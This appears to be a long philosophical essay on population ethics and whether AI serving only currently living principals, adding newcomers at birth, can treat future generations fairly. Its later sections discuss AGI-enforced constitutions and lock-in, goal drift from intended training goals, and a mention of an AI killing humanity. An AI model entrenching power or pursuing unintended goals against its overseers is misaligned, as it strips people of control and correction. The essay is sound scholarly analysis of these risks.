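A more modest proposal is to compare outcomes only by how they affect people who exist in both. *The Value of a Person* states a principle of this kind, called the constituency principle, for adding one person with a good life. Suppose we could create Amy with either forty or sixty good years, and nobody else would be affected. By this principle, each option is exactly as good as not creating her. It should follow that the two lives are equally good, but sixty years is plainly better for Amy.

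Parfit has a worse case for anyone who compares outcomes this way:

- In outcome D, Mary lives to 70 and Kate to 50.
- In outcome E, Kate lives to 60 and Ruth to 25.
- In outcome F, Ruth lives to 30 and Jill to 10.

Only Kate exists in both D and E, and she does better in E. Only Ruth exists in both E and F, and she does better in F. Each step therefore looks like an improvement, but the two steps together replace 120 years of life with 40.

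He also imagines that we discover how to live for a thousand years, but that doing so makes us unable to have children, and that everyone chooses to do it. Human history ends when they die, and nobody is worse off. If these people had an intent-aligned AI, it could follow inclusion at birth perfectly, because there would be no more births.

Some defenders try to keep the Asymmetry while condemning the choice of a worse-off population. Johann Frick, in a 2020 paper on conditional reasons, argues that we should judge each possible person's life by that person's own standard. In *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, Pummer (2024) explains that, on this proposal, creating Amy with a welfare of 40 would satisfy the Amy-standard less well than creating Bobby with 60 would satisfy the Bobby-standard. Since the proposal treats the standards as being of the same kind, it gives us a reason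 to create Bobby instead. Pummer doubts that they are the same in the way Frick needs. If Amy is created, she has nothing to complain about, and Bobby doesn't exist to complain.

### Parfit's wide principle

Parfit's own solution builds on the idea that people can benefit from coming into existence. In *On Doing the Best for Our Children*, Parfit summed up Narveson's view with the principle "It is better to do what affects people for the better". His later Wide Principle is still about effects on people, but it doesn't require that anyone be worse off. Under this principle, one outcome is in one way worse than another if it benefits people less than the other would have, even if the people are different. Depletion is then worse in this way because it benefits the people who live under it less than Conservation would have benefited others.

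When two outcomes contain different numbers of people, "benefits people more" could mean a greater total benefit or a greater benefit to each person. Parfit counts both, in what he calls the Wide Dual Principle. He compares a million people at level 1,000 with a hundred billion people at level 1, whose lives are barely worth living. The larger population has a hundred times the total benefit, but each member gets a thousandth as much. Parfit thinks it plausible that the smaller population is better, because the benefit to each person matters more here.

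When applied to the stars, this principle favours Settlement if lives are equally good under both options, because the total benefit is a thousand times greater and each person benefits equally. If life under Estates were a thousand times better, the totals would be equal and the principle would favour Estates, because each person would benefit more. Between these cases, the answer depends on how to weigh total benefit against benefit per person, which Parfit left largely open. The principle probably favours Settlement in most plausible versions of the story, since even a very large estate is unlikely to make life hundreds of times better.

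This gives up much of Narveson's view. Merely possible people now affect how outcomes compare, and Barnett's complaint applies again, because 10^23 good lives would be an immense benefit.

Parfit leaves room for favouring existing people when we decide what we ought to do. Suppose Jack is seventy and about to die. We can give him one more year, in which case Sally will be born and live to sixty, or we can let him die, in which case Jane will be born instead and live to eighty. The outcome with Jane is better, but Parfit finds it fairly plausible that we ought to save Jack. Similarly, the living might be entitled to keep some benefits for themselves under Estates, but they couldn't say that nothing is lost by doing so.

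### Pummer's permitting reasons

Pummer stays closer to Narveson by asking what we may do rather than which outcomes are better. He starts by distinguishing two kinds of reason. If you could stop a boulder from killing a stranger only by putting your legs in its path, the stranger's life would give you a *requiring reason* to do it. The loss of your legs would give you a *permitting reason* not to, strong enough to make refusing acceptable.

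On his view, the suffering in a possible person's life is a requiring reason not to create them. Their happiness is a permitting reason to create them, but never a requiring one. If Amy would have sixty years of happiness and six months of suffering, her suffering counts against creating her, but her happiness makes it permissible. If we could instead create Bobby, with sixty years of happiness and no suffering, it would be wrong to create Amy. She would have no more happiness than Bobby, so nothing would justify the extra suffering. This explains what is wrong with many choices like Depletion without assuming that people who never exist have a complaint.

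The appeal to suffering works less well when the populations differ only in happiness. If neither Amy nor Bobby would suffer, and Amy would have forty happy years to Bobby's sixty, Pummer accepts that we may create either. He suggests that people who disagree are failing to imagine a life without even mild boredom. But if both would also suffer for six months, he thinks it wrong to create Amy, because Bobby's additional happiness weakens the reason against creating him and nothing does the same for her. Together, these verdicts seem to imply, oddly, that adding one identical headache to each life would be enough to make creating Amy wrong. Real lives all contain some suffering, so the oddity may seldom matter in practice, but it suggests that suffering isn't the whole explanation.

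Pummer's view of population choices permits the living to choose Estates. He says there is "no moral pressure to colonize space" if the only result would be more happiness. The suffering in Settlement's thousand trillion lives even counts against it. The happiness in those lives could still make Settlement permissible, perhaps even if it left the living somewhat worse off. He finds it plausible that it is sometimes permissible to create 10^20 happy people even if that means failing to save a hundred existing ones.

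He is much stricter about the quality of future people's lives. Suppose the ten billion told their AI to follow a policy that filled later centuries with avoidable suffering, when another policy would have led to different people with equally happy lives and less pain. In his view, they would be acting wrongly from the start, and the fact that the sufferers would become principals at birth would not excuse them.

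## Why people cannot easily object to the choice that produced them

Inclusion at birth corrects a decision only if someone born later objects to it. Ida could object to the pumping because it was using up water she would otherwise have had. People born centuries after a decision are seldom in her position. Suppose that an intent-aligned AI carries out Depletion, and that Vera is born three hundred years later, when the resources have run short. She becomes a principal at birth, and her life is hard but worth living. Life under Conservation would have been easier, but other people would have been living it, so Vera would be wrong to tell the AI that her ancestors made her worse off.

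In *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation Model* (2007), Tännsjö built a general argument on cases like Vera's. He was writing about democracy and wanted to know who should take part in a decision.

### The all-affected principle

A common answer is the *all-affected principle*. The political scientist Robert Dahl's version, quoted in *Representing the Future* (Campos 2020), gives "everyone who is affected by the decisions" of a government a right to participate in it. Tännsjö thinks this is the natural principle for anyone who sees democracy as a fair way of adding up people's interests, a view he calls the aggregation model. He would give each person influence in proportion to their stake, which is the difference between the best and worst outcomes the decision could have for them. If a new airport would reduce Ann's welfare by 20 units and Bob's by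 1, Ann should have twenty times as much say.

Future people seem to wreck the principle. Tännsjö sets out the difficulty like this:

1. Everyone whom a decision affects should take part in it.
2. Our ordinary political decisions affect future people.
3. We have no way to include future people in making those decisions.
4. So the all-affected principle is wrong, or at least utopian.

Some theorists reject step 3 and want to reserve seats in parliament for representatives of future people. Tännsjö replies that future people could never hold such representatives responsible, and Campos agrees that someone they can neither authorise nor dismiss is not, strictly speaking, their representative. Tännsjö also rejects the compromise of including as many of the affected people as we can. He argues that if the people with the most at stake are missing, including the others may only bias the decision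 in favour of those included, and that it might be better to include nobody.

Inclusion at birth looks like that compromise. When the AI divides the stars, it consults the ten billion people alive at the time, but not the trillion who will later live with the result.

Tännsjö keeps the principle by denying step 2. He argues that we do not affect future people, other than our close descendants, in the ordinary sense of making them better or worse off.

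Tännsjö starts with necessary people, those who will exist whichever choice is made. Like Parfit, he thinks that major political decisions leave hardly any of them a few generations ahead. A government can start a nuclear war that ends the human race, but ordinary policies also change who is born. One example is the Erasmus student exchange programme, which has involved more than 15 million people since 1987. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the European Commission found that it may have led to more than a million babies, most of whom would very likely not exist if neither parent had taken part. Tännsjö allows that a few distant people might exist either way, but they would probably live somewhere so isolated that the decision makes no significant difference to them, because a chain of causes strong enough to change their lives would probably also have changed who was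 born.

Actual people owe their existence to the decision, so a different decision would not have given them better lives. Vera is one of them.

That leaves merely possible people. Tännsjö imagines a choice between a future with nobody in it, one with a few extremely happy people, and one with many moderately happy people. Whichever we choose, nobody will protest. The empty future has nobody in it to protest, and the extremely happy people have no reason to. The moderately happy people might have liked to be happier, but that was never an option for them.

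The same is true of the choice about how to use the stars. Under Estates, a trillion people grow up with plenty of room and have no self-interested ground for complaint. The thousand trillion people under Settlement have none either, as long as their lives are good. The 999 trillion who exist only under Settlement cannot object to Estates, because if it is chosen they never exist. If an AI carried out either plan and waited for its victims to object, none would.

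Tännsjö argues that any future person whose life is worth living must be happy that we disposed of our nuclear waste as we did, because otherwise she would not exist. He often met the objection that future people, whoever they turn out to be, will share an interest in our not leaving the waste where it can leak. He calls this fallacious and finds it hard to believe that they could all share an interest that none of them has individually.

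This reply is right about the original decision but too hasty about what can be done afterward. A woman living beside the leak has every interest in someone stopping it, even though she has no interest in our having buried the waste somewhere better before she was conceived.

Crespi (2011) draws the most extreme conclusion from the argument, which is that, on conventional ethical premises, we have no obligations to generations so distant that our choices will have altered the identities of all their members, because they would endorse any policy we might pursue. Tännsjö disagrees. He believes that careless disposal of nuclear waste would be wrong, and infers that we must explain why without appealing to the interests of the people who live with the waste.

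### Who can still complain

The effects Parfit describes take time to spread, so many people born soon after a decision would have existed anyway. Suppose that after a new policy begins, the share of births that would also have happened without it falls by an invented rate of 3% a year. The share is 74% after ten years, 22% after fifty, and about one birth in 440 after two centuries. Of everyone born in the first thirty years, roughly two-thirds would have existed either way. If the policy poisons those people's water, they have the same straightforward complaint as Ida.

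Depletion avoids such complaints only because its bad effects take two centuries to begin, so a policy that does its damage early is open to them. Nonidentity is therefore a much weaker objection to inclusion at birth when the AI's decisions go wrong within a generation or so, as many presumably would.

Individuals can also harm distant people directly, as in the broken glass example. Alan Carter argued in 2001 that the case against obligations to future people holds only if we think of a society as choosing policies as a whole and ignore its individual members. Tännsjö partly agrees, accepting that someone who hides a can of poisoned food that kills a person many generations later has harmed that person. But he thinks such cases matter little to governments, whose decisions change who is born. An AI acting for ten billion people would have effects more like a government's than an individual's.

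More important, nonidentity rules out objections only to what happened before a person's conception. Suppose that when Vera is thirty, some of the resources remain and the AI is about to use up another year's worth. She will exist whether or not it goes ahead, so next year's extraction is a same-people choice for her, and she can object to it like everyone else alive. She may well have a grievance against the neighbours who vote to continue the extraction, even though she has none against the founders who began it. Inclusion at birth can therefore do more about a policy that the AI has to keep carrying out than about a decision that it carried out once, long ago.

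People whose lives are not worth living are a different exception. Tännsjö adds a fourth future to his three, in which our decision creates many miserable people, and he expects them to ask why we did this to them. Oddly, he still denies that we affected them, arguing that if we had spared them they would never have existed, which would not have improved their situation. Parfit's reply, that a life of suffering can be bad for the person who lives it, seems better. But even if their complaint is sound, they get a vote only once they are already suffering, and they cannot use it as infants.

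Those who do object may also lose. If one person in a thousand under Settlement had a life not worth living, there would be a trillion such people, as many as would ever live under Estates. But the other principals would outnumber them by 999 to 1 and would have good lives to be grateful for.

### Could Vera have been harmed all the same?

Several philosophers have tried to show that Vera can object after all. *Harms to Future People and Procreative Intentions* describes a proposal by Melinda Roberts that relies on how unlikely Vera's existence was. Before the founders chose, the chance that she would exist was tiny under both Depletion and Conservation. If that chance was p in both cases, and her life would be worth 50 under Depletion and 80 under Conservation, her prospects were 50p and 80p. Roberts holds that Depletion made Vera worse off because she could have existed without the harm,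 at the same tiny odds.

If we count prospects this way, though, it is hard to see why we should count only Vera's, since everyone who might have existed but never did also had a tiny chance. If Settlement has a thousand times as many places to fill from the same pool of possible people, each of them has a thousand times the chance of existing under it. Everyone born under Estates could then complain that it gave them a poor chance of existing, even though they do exist.

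Another reply is that Vera would not have been a different person. Wolf, in *Do Future Persons Presently Have Alternate Possible Identities?*, argues that our standards for identifying people across possible worlds are too vague to support such fine distinctions, and that the same child could be born either genetically impaired or healthy. This has some appeal in Clare's case, since her child would have the same parents whether or not she waited two months. It is much harder to accept in Vera's case, since most of her recent ancestors would never have existed under Conservation. And no account of identity can remove a difference in how many people exist. Even if we matched everyone under Estates with somebody under Settlement, 999 trillion people would be left over.

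The most developed reply changes what counts as harm. Normally, an act harms someone if it leaves her worse off than she would otherwise have been. Lukas Meyer, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry, defends a *threshold conception*, on which an act can harm a person by bringing her into existence below a level of well-being that we owe to everyone. This test doesn't require comparing her life with never existing, or with the lives of the people who would have existed instead.

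Vera's 50 means that the founders harmed her if the threshold is 60, but not if it is 40. Meyer favours a standard of sufficiency, which he thinks we could define by basic needs such as food. Other writers want an especially low threshold for causing someone to exist, so that we do wrong only if her potential or lifespan is drastically reduced. Setting the threshold at the average well-being of a person's contemporaries would not help Vera, because everyone around her is equally badly off.

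Many bad choices also put no one below the threshold. If Depletion had given people lives worth 65 when Conservation would have given others 80, nobody would have been below 60, so nobody could complain. Meyer accepts that his view gives a reason against creating people below the threshold but no reason in favour of creating people above it. The threshold also misses harms to existing people who are well off. A thief who takes a rich man's new convertible has surely harmed him, even though the man remains far above any plausible threshold. Meyer therefore uses the ordinary comparison wherever it works and the threshold where it doesn't. This counts the theft as a harm but still gives no one under Estates a complaint.

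A related reply is that the founders violated Vera's rights. She had no rights when they chose, because she did not exist. But she has them now, and the founders could foresee that their policy would leave her unable to exercise them. The usual answer is that she would waive any such right, because she would never have lived if the founders had respected it. Some philosophers conclude that the founders harmed her without wronging her.

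Meyer thinks a waiver of this kind does not settle the matter, because someone can have a legitimate complaint about an act without wishing it had never happened. That is certainly possible. If a driver runs a red light and breaks your leg, and you meet your future husband in hospital, you may be glad it all happened, but the driver still wronged you. However, the driver could have avoided injuring you, whereas the founders had no way to give Vera a life worth 60. Her complaint amounts to saying that they should have made sure nobody would ever be in her position, which sounds more like a judgment of their policy than a personal grievance.

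### Governed rather than affected

Theorists of green democracy had hoped to use the all-affected principle on behalf of future generations. In 2008 the political theorist Clare Heyward examined whether the principle can include future people, given the nonidentity problem. The answer depends on what "affected" means. If it means "made better or worse off than otherwise", Tännsjö's argument holds for nearly everyone in the far future. If it means only that a decision shapes the conditions in which someone lives, then Vera is as affected as anyone could be. Lawrence and Reder (2025) seem to prefer the looser sense, since they still use the principle to argue that future generations should have proxies in international politics.

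The looser sense also has a problem. The principle was meant to give people a say because they have interests at stake, but as Tännsjö measures stakes, Vera has none in the choice between Depletion and Conservation unless we compare her life with nonexistence.

Emmelhainz (2018), in *Intergenerational legitimacy and environmental politics*, a draft that names Tännsjö among its opponents, proposes a different test. A democratic government must ensure some representation for everyone it governs, and present decisions govern later members of the same community. Since those members cannot take part yet, Emmelhainz suggests that experts could represent their interests. Whether the founders improved or damaged Vera's life, she has to live under their rules, as she would under a benevolent dictator's. Gosseries, in *Can We Rule the Future (and Does It Matter)?*, raises the difficulty that no generation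 can enforce anything after it is gone. An AI that kept carrying out its first principals' instructions could remove that difficulty, to the detriment of the people who had to live under those instructions.

This is probably the best argument for giving Vera a say. She can object to living under other people's rules without showing that anyone harmed her, and including her at birth meets that objection as long as the rules can still change. But nobody governs people who never exist, so the argument doesn't extend to the missing inhabitants of Settlement.

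### Why being glad does not justify the choice

Instead of complaining, Vera might be delighted with Depletion, which gave her a life, a husband and two children. Crespi thinks such endorsement clears us of any wrongdoing. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning and the Significance of Future Desires*, explains what is wrong with relying on such endorsement.

We often decide what to do by predicting that we will be glad we did it. Harman once chose to work on a paper instead of going to a film for this reason, and she thinks her reasoning was good. But a fourteen-year-old girl could reason the same way about having a baby, because she would love the child and be glad that he existed. If she waited until her twenties, she would have a different child and be glad she had that one, so this reasoning would support either choice.

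Harman thinks the girl can still choose wrongly, because her life will go so much better if she waits that it would be unreasonable not to. Nor can she settle the matter by asking which choice would make her *more* glad. Harman imagines Mary, who has four children and is only just making ends meet. A fifth would leave all of them considerably worse off, so Mary ought to stop at four. Yet if she stops, she will be only mildly glad to have been prudent, whereas if she has the fifth, she will find the thought of that child not existing unbearable.

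Harman thinks the young mother may admit that waiting would have been better overall and still reasonably prefer that her child exists, because she now loves the child. Before she conceived, she had no such attachment, so she could not use it as a reason to go ahead. So a preference can be reasonable afterwards and unreasonable beforehand, even if the person has learned nothing in between. In the film case, by contrast, Harman would be glad she had worked *because* working was the better choice, and her gladness was therefore evidence that she should work.

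Vera's gladness is like the mother's. It is reasonable, but it comes from attachments that the founders did not have and could not use to justify their choice. Under Conservation, different people would have been just as glad. If the AI polled each generation on whether its ancestors had chosen well, it would get a favourable answer under either policy and learn almost nothing about which was better.

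The problem extends to people who would have existed anyway. In Harman's most controversial example, parents decline a cochlear implant for their deaf baby. He is the same child either way, but deafness shapes his character and friendships, and both he and his parents may reasonably be glad that he became the man he is. Harman still thinks the parents should have chosen the implant. If she is right about how such attachments work, some people with good grounds for complaint will never complain. For example, a man brought up in a private star system, light years from the nearest town, may love the quiet too much to miss the company he could have had.

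### Judging a choice without being its victim

Vera can be glad the founders chose Depletion, accept that they did her no harm, and still think they chose wrongly. She only has to believe they should have cared about how well people would live, whoever those people turned out to be. She could hold this belief on Parfit's wide person-affecting principle, or on any impersonal view that compares the lives in the two outcomes.

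Tännsjö reaches the same conclusion. He is a total utilitarian, meaning that he judges outcomes by the sum of everyone's well-being, so he readily accepts that an act can be wrong even if it wrongs nobody in particular. He finds it harder to fit this into a democracy that only adds up interests, because no voter, present or future, has the relevant interest. He briefly considers giving possible people representatives but finds the idea too fanciful. For decisions about the future, he instead turns to an *epistemic model* of democracy, in which voting is a way of finding the right answer. A vote then expresses a belief about what ought to happen, and people can have such beliefs about choices that do not harm them.

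The model is based on a theorem by the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. Suppose a question has a correct answer and each voter, judging independently, has a 55% chance of getting it right. A majority of 101 voters will be right about 84% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 more than 99.9% of the time. But if each voter has only a 45% chance, the majority will be wrong at those same rates.

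Parfit's example of two medical programmes suggests that an objection to a choice can matter just as much when the choice has no victim. One programme tests pregnant women for a condition that would handicap the child, and treats the fetus. The other tests women before they conceive, and those with the condition take a harmless treatment and wait two months before conceiving. Both would prevent the same handicap about equally often, but there is money for only one. If the government cancels the pregnancy tests, the handicapped children can say that they would otherwise have been healthy. If it cancels the preconception tests, the handicapped children cannot say this, because other children would have been born in their place. Parfit holds that this makes no moral difference and that the two programmes are equally worthwhile. Meyer's combined account of harm may not support him, since on one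 reading it gives an additional reason against cancelling the pregnancy tests. Even so, it would be very strange to think that the preconception programme hardly mattered.

Partridge accepts that if harming people means making them worse off than they would otherwise have been, distant generations can neither praise nor blame us for how we provide for them. He thinks this refutes the principle that only effects on particular people matter, while Heyd would rather keep the principle and accept the result.

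*Future generations in democracy* reaches a conclusion close to Tännsjö's with a different argument. It argues that genuine representation of future people has democratic drawbacks, including a loss of political equality, and that what matters is impartial deliberation that takes sufficient account of everyone's interests. An AI's principals could deliberate this way even before the people concerned are born.

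Such judgements may be unreliable. Condorcet's theorem applies only if voters judge independently, aim at the right answer and do better than chance, and nobody knows whether people do better than chance on how many others ought to exist. Voters who agree with Narveson will see nothing wrong with Estates, while those who agree with Tännsjö will see an enormous loss. Voters are also not independent if they all grew up on estates and love them for the same reasons, let alone if their predecessors designed them to approve. Tännsjö defers the question of how to make an epistemic democracy work.

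Still, newcomers can act on their judgement. Vera's generation can decide that the founders were wrong and tell the AI to conserve what remains. The trillion people of Estates can do more. Suppose that after five centuries the star systems are still nearly as habitable as before, and these people have come to believe that most of the systems should hold towns. If they open half the systems to settlers, roughly 500 trillion more people could live there.

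The people born later would not be the people who would have lived under Settlement, and a person-affecting view gives us no reason to regret the difference or make up for it. On an impersonal view, it doesn't matter that they are different people, so good lives begun late can replace most of the good lives that Estates prevented. Nothing can replace the health of the child who stepped on the glass in the same way. Nonidentity leaves no one to speak for the people who would have lived under Settlement, but it also makes it easier to put things right without them, provided that the heirs to the estates still have the power to open the estates.

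## Decisions that are final before the next generation can take part

The heirs to the estates may not have the power to open them, just as Ida could do nothing about the groundwater once the adults had sold it all. Some people who study advanced AI think many of the most important decisions could become just as final within a few decades.

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman make the argument at length in *AGI and Lock-in*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do more or less any intellectual work that people can. The philosopher William MacAskill builds on their work in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) and uses their definition of lock-in. By this definition, lock-in can occur even while things keep changing. If either the United States or China came to dominate the world, its government might change dramatically over the centuries, but the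 future could still depend heavily on which of the two it was. Lock-in can also occur when the people in charge are able to change course but never want to.

### A constitution that an AI enforces

Laws depend on the people who apply them. Judges and police officers die, and their successors read the same words differently. MacAskill, summarising Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, describes how a government with no serious rivals could get round this:

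1. It trains an AGI to understand a constitution, which could be very complicated, and to have the enforcement of that constitution as its goal.
2. It gives the AGI the means to enforce it. The AGI might run the country outright. Alternatively, all military and police robots might obey the constitution, stop anyone from building robots that don't, and refer unclear cases to the AGI.
3. It stores copies of the AGI in several places, so that no single accident or attack can destroy it.
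4. As the working versions learn and change, it reloads the original to check that they still have the goals they started with.

MacAskill compares the last step to conjuring the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what they meant, instead of leaving the interpretation to the Supreme Court. Madison himself thought that people born under a law accept it if they don't object. The AGI would keep enforcing this constitution however much the people born under it objected.

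The case for inclusion at birth assumed that an aligned AI serves whoever its principals currently are, but this AGI serves the founders' text. That text might give everyone a vote at birth, and the AGI would count the votes faithfully, but only on questions the founders had left open.

A world government would make this easier, but a single country could do it within its own borders. Two countries could also bind themselves with a treaty, provided each could verify that the other's military and police AIs were loyal to the treaty. MacAskill thinks some such treaties would appeal to both sides because they would avoid the waste of economic conflict or war.

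The reloading step looks less secure than the others. An AGI stored in 2040 would have no information about the world of 2400, and the obvious candidates to brief it are the AIs it is supposed to check. It could question several of them separately, which would help. The scheme also preserves whatever goal the AGI acquired in training, which may differ from the one its makers intended, so people born later would be stuck with the founders' mistakes as well as their intentions.

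### The first division of the stars

A decision can also become final without central enforcement. Military theorists call a situation *defence-dominant* when holding territory is much easier than taking it. Castles and trenches gave defenders the advantage until attackers found ways past them. MacAskill thinks star systems might be permanently defence-dominant, in which case whoever held them first could keep them indefinitely.

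Who first owns the star systems, and how they become owners, would then matter enormously. A first-come, first-served rule would give the systems to whichever groups are most powerful when settlement begins, and an auction would give them to the richest. A more principled procedure might still rest on a mistaken principle. Owners could later sell or give away systems, but the final distribution would still depend heavily on the first one.

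The equal division under Estates is about as fair to the living as a division could be. Suppose each estate has its own defences, run by an AI loyal to its owner. Five centuries later, nearly all the newcomers vote to open half the systems to settlers, and the owners refuse. If attacking a system takes a thousand times the resources of defending it, the majority can pass the motion but not enforce it. If one AI had kept control of all the defences and still answered to everybody, the vote would have worked. So the value of a vote at birth depends partly on whether the first principals keep the AI in common or divide it along with the star systems.

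Space could be divided up early. According to MacAskill, the sun probably puts out enough energy in minutes or hours to send small spacecraft, at close to the speed of light, to every star system in the Milky Way and to the galaxies beyond. Each would carry an AGI, tiny robots that could build an industrial base, and a radio telescope to receive further instructions. The people who launched the spacecraft would then own these places, possibly before deciding what instructions to send.

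### Short terms in power that buy longer ones

A group could secure permanent power in stages. MacAskill imagines the leaders of a new world government who can make it very likely that they will stay in power for ten years. They use those ten years to secure another twenty, and those twenty to secure another forty. He calls this *lock-in escape velocity*. After seven such terms they would have ruled for 1,270 years. A child born the day they took office would turn eighteen during the second term, when the leaders were already preparing the third.

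Whether this works depends on how the chance of losing power changes from one term to the next. If it is 10% in every term, the leaders have a 48% chance of surviving all seven, and they are certain to fall eventually. If it starts at 10% and halves each term, they have about an 81% chance of never falling. Longer terms are therefore not enough on their own, because the chance of losing power in each term also has to keep falling, and quickly.

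MacAskill suspects that it may already be possible to start such a sequence. The American founders may have done so by accident. They wrote liberal values into a constitution, and those values have survived in recognisable form for about 250 years. If the United States led the way to superintelligence and had AGIs enforce institutions based on the same values, the founders would have shaped the very long run. Jefferson wanted every constitution to expire after nineteen years, so he would presumably have objected strongly to this outcome.

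People could do this with good intentions. Whatever someone values, having power later helps them protect it, and leaving the future open can look irresponsible. MacAskill asks whether you would want to risk a fascist regime taking over at some point. Most people wouldn't, and giving every newcomer a vote carries some risk of that kind.

### Newcomers made to agree

In each of these cases, the newcomers want something they cannot get. More subtly, they might get everything they vote for and still change nothing, because earlier people decided what they would want.

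MacAskill expects the vast majority of the beings we create after AGI to be AIs, whose makers will choose their preferences. He thinks parents will probably be able to choose the preferences of biological children too, once the technology is good enough. He thinks the people in a future dictatorship are much more likely to support the regime sincerely, because they were created to support it, than to hate it secretly, as people tend to imagine. The dictator would then have no need to spy on anyone.

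This does not require a dictator. Suppose each of the ten billion makes ten successors who share their maker's views about the stars. The hundred billion new principals can outvote the old ones ten to one, but public opinion has not changed. If the AI asked them whether Estates had been a good idea, their answers would only repeat what the ten billion already thought.

Their agreement would also be poor evidence that the plan was good, because Condorcet's theorem applies only to voters who judge independently. If all the voters share one judgement that somebody else designed, the majority is no more likely to be right than a single voter.

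Ordinary parents also try to pass on their values. Many succeed, but not reliably, and the failures have been useful. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones with better ideas replace them. MacAskill wonders whether moral progress works in the same way, and depends on new people whose upbringing did not shape their views too strongly. If so, the first generation able to design its successors might make its own moral views permanent without meaning any harm, because it would be passing on its values as most parents do, but with better tools.

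Adults might do something similar to themselves. MacAskill describes a religious zealot who chooses to become so certain that no evidence could change his mind, and a partisan who proves his loyalty by making it irrevocable. Ordinary people might face pressure to become permanently horrified by views their community finds repugnant. An electorate of such people could live for thousands of years and keep holding elections with no prospect of a different result.

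### Voters who can be copied

Inclusion at birth assumes that births are slow and that nobody can create large numbers of people at will. Neither would be true of digital minds (minds that run on computers). Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman have raised the problem that one vote per mind cannot work if anybody with enough hardware can create as many voters as they like.

When Ida turned twenty, the islanders voted three to two to stop the pumping. If her mother's ally had been a digital mind, he could have made two copies of himself the night before, and the vote would have been four to three to keep the pumps running. If a mind and all its copies each copied themselves once a day, they would outnumber ten billion people after 34 days.

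The islanders could have made all the copies share one vote, which would stop anyone from packing the electorate. But after fifty years apart, the three allies would have different friends and opinions, and each would still have only a third of a vote because of how he came into existence. The islanders could instead have restricted who may create new minds, but then the existing voters would decide who joined them.

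The simplest solution would be to give digital minds no vote at all. The incumbents would have a respectable reason for this, since they could otherwise lose control of everything within weeks. But if MacAskill is right that most new beings will be AIs, a rule that everyone becomes a principal at birth would then apply to only a small minority of new beings. So either newcomers outvote the incumbents, perhaps on behalf of whoever paid for them, or the incumbents limit the newcomers' voting weight. A workable compromise may exist, but today's principals would have to design it and put it in place before the copying starts.

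### A child born in December 2026

A child born this month will turn eighteen in December 2044. Including her at birth would make her a principal immediately, but until she turns eighteen, a guardian who is already alive would act for her, as Nora did for Ida.

Forecasts of when AI will be able to replace human work differ a lot. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030, when the child will turn four. In a debate Patel published later that month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave 2040, when she will turn fourteen, as his median estimate for full automation. MacAskill cites the forecasting site Metaculus, which in August 2025 gave a 77% chance of AGI by 2045. Even on the slower of these estimates, AI is more likely than not to be doing everyone's work before she can vote.

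MacAskill expects the other technologies that make lock-in possible to follow AGI over years or decades, so lock-in may come later than AGI. Suppose full automation arrives in 2040 and the important decisions become final twenty years later. A child born in December 2026 will be thirty-three or thirty-four by then, but their generation will still be a minority of voters. If people vote from eighteen and die at eighty in a stable population, everyone born since December 2026 will make up only about a quarter of the voters in December 2060, and will not reach half until 2075.

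Delaying lock-in would let more people take part, but there would still be a last generation with much of a say. Someone born in 2150 would be too late to take part in a decision that became final in 2060 or even 2140.

### Staking everyone's future on a longer life

The most final decision would be one that killed everybody. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, shows why an AI serving living people might take a large risk of this, even though those people would die too if it happened.

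Bostrom asks when existing people would benefit from the launch of *superintelligence*, AI far more capable than any human. He puts their average remaining life expectancy at 40 years, which is roughly global life expectancy at birth, 73, minus the median age. If superintelligence went well, he assumes, medicine could keep everyone's annual risk of death at about that of a healthy twenty-year-old today. That risk is about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone immediately, launching it increases life expectancy when

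(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever x is below about 97%. At a 90% risk of extinction, the average person could expect 140 years, over three times what they have now. Bostrom therefore compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal, and rejects the usual comparison with Russian roulette. The result depends heavily on the size of the prize. If superintelligence added only twenty years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

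Launching immediately is not the only alternative to never launching, since waiting allows time for safety research. Bostrom lets the risk start at p and fall at a steady rate r, while people die at a rate m₀ before the launch and m₁ after a successful one. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the reduction in risk outweighs the deaths in the meantime, and the best time to launch is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

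With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the wait comes to about eight months, and the risk at launch is still nearly 19%. Bostrom also tries more cautious assumptions, because few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying on the spot. Even with a moderate aversion to risk, a 3% annual discount on later years and a life twice as good after the launch, the wait grows only to about thirteen months.

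Giving newborns a vote would make little difference to this. A newborn has about 73 years to lose instead of 40. With a constant death rate for simplicity, the same formula gives her a wait of just under six years, while somebody with ten years left should want to launch at once. The highest risk at which she would benefit from an immediate launch is 95%, compared with 97% for someone with 40 years left. The difference is small because superintelligence could extend a newborn's life, as it could everyone else's. The people who lose most from extinction, on any view that counts them, are those who have not been conceived yet.

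Bostrom notes that the risk could stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. His model therefore treats a 50% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of half the population. The two are the same for existing people trying to live as long as possible. But if half the population survives, they can have children who condemn the decision and govern differently, whereas extinction leaves no later principals to review it. MacAskill thinks an AI that killed humanity would probably build a civilisation of its own, but that civilisation would not owe its existence to anyone's right to be included at birth.

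Success would create a different problem. With an annual death rate of one in 1,400, half of the people alive at the launch would still be alive 970 years later. They would presumably have firm views about who owned what, and they would still be principals.

### What Bostrom's critics say

In the comments under the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says this way of counting is not a stance he would "all-things-considered endorse". He thinks it may be one component of a more plausible view, and that it is worth isolating to see what it implies. In the paper itself, he leaves an impersonal analysis for future work and says that his models do not on their own support any particular policy.

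One commenter replies that any earlier generation could have reasoned the same way. If people in 1500 had had a small chance of living for 1,400 years, the same calculation would have favored risking everything for it, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. This is a powerful objection for anyone who thinks our existence has value apart from its value to people in 1500. Someone with a strictly person-affecting view can answer that if those people had gambled and lost, we would never have existed, so we could not have minded.

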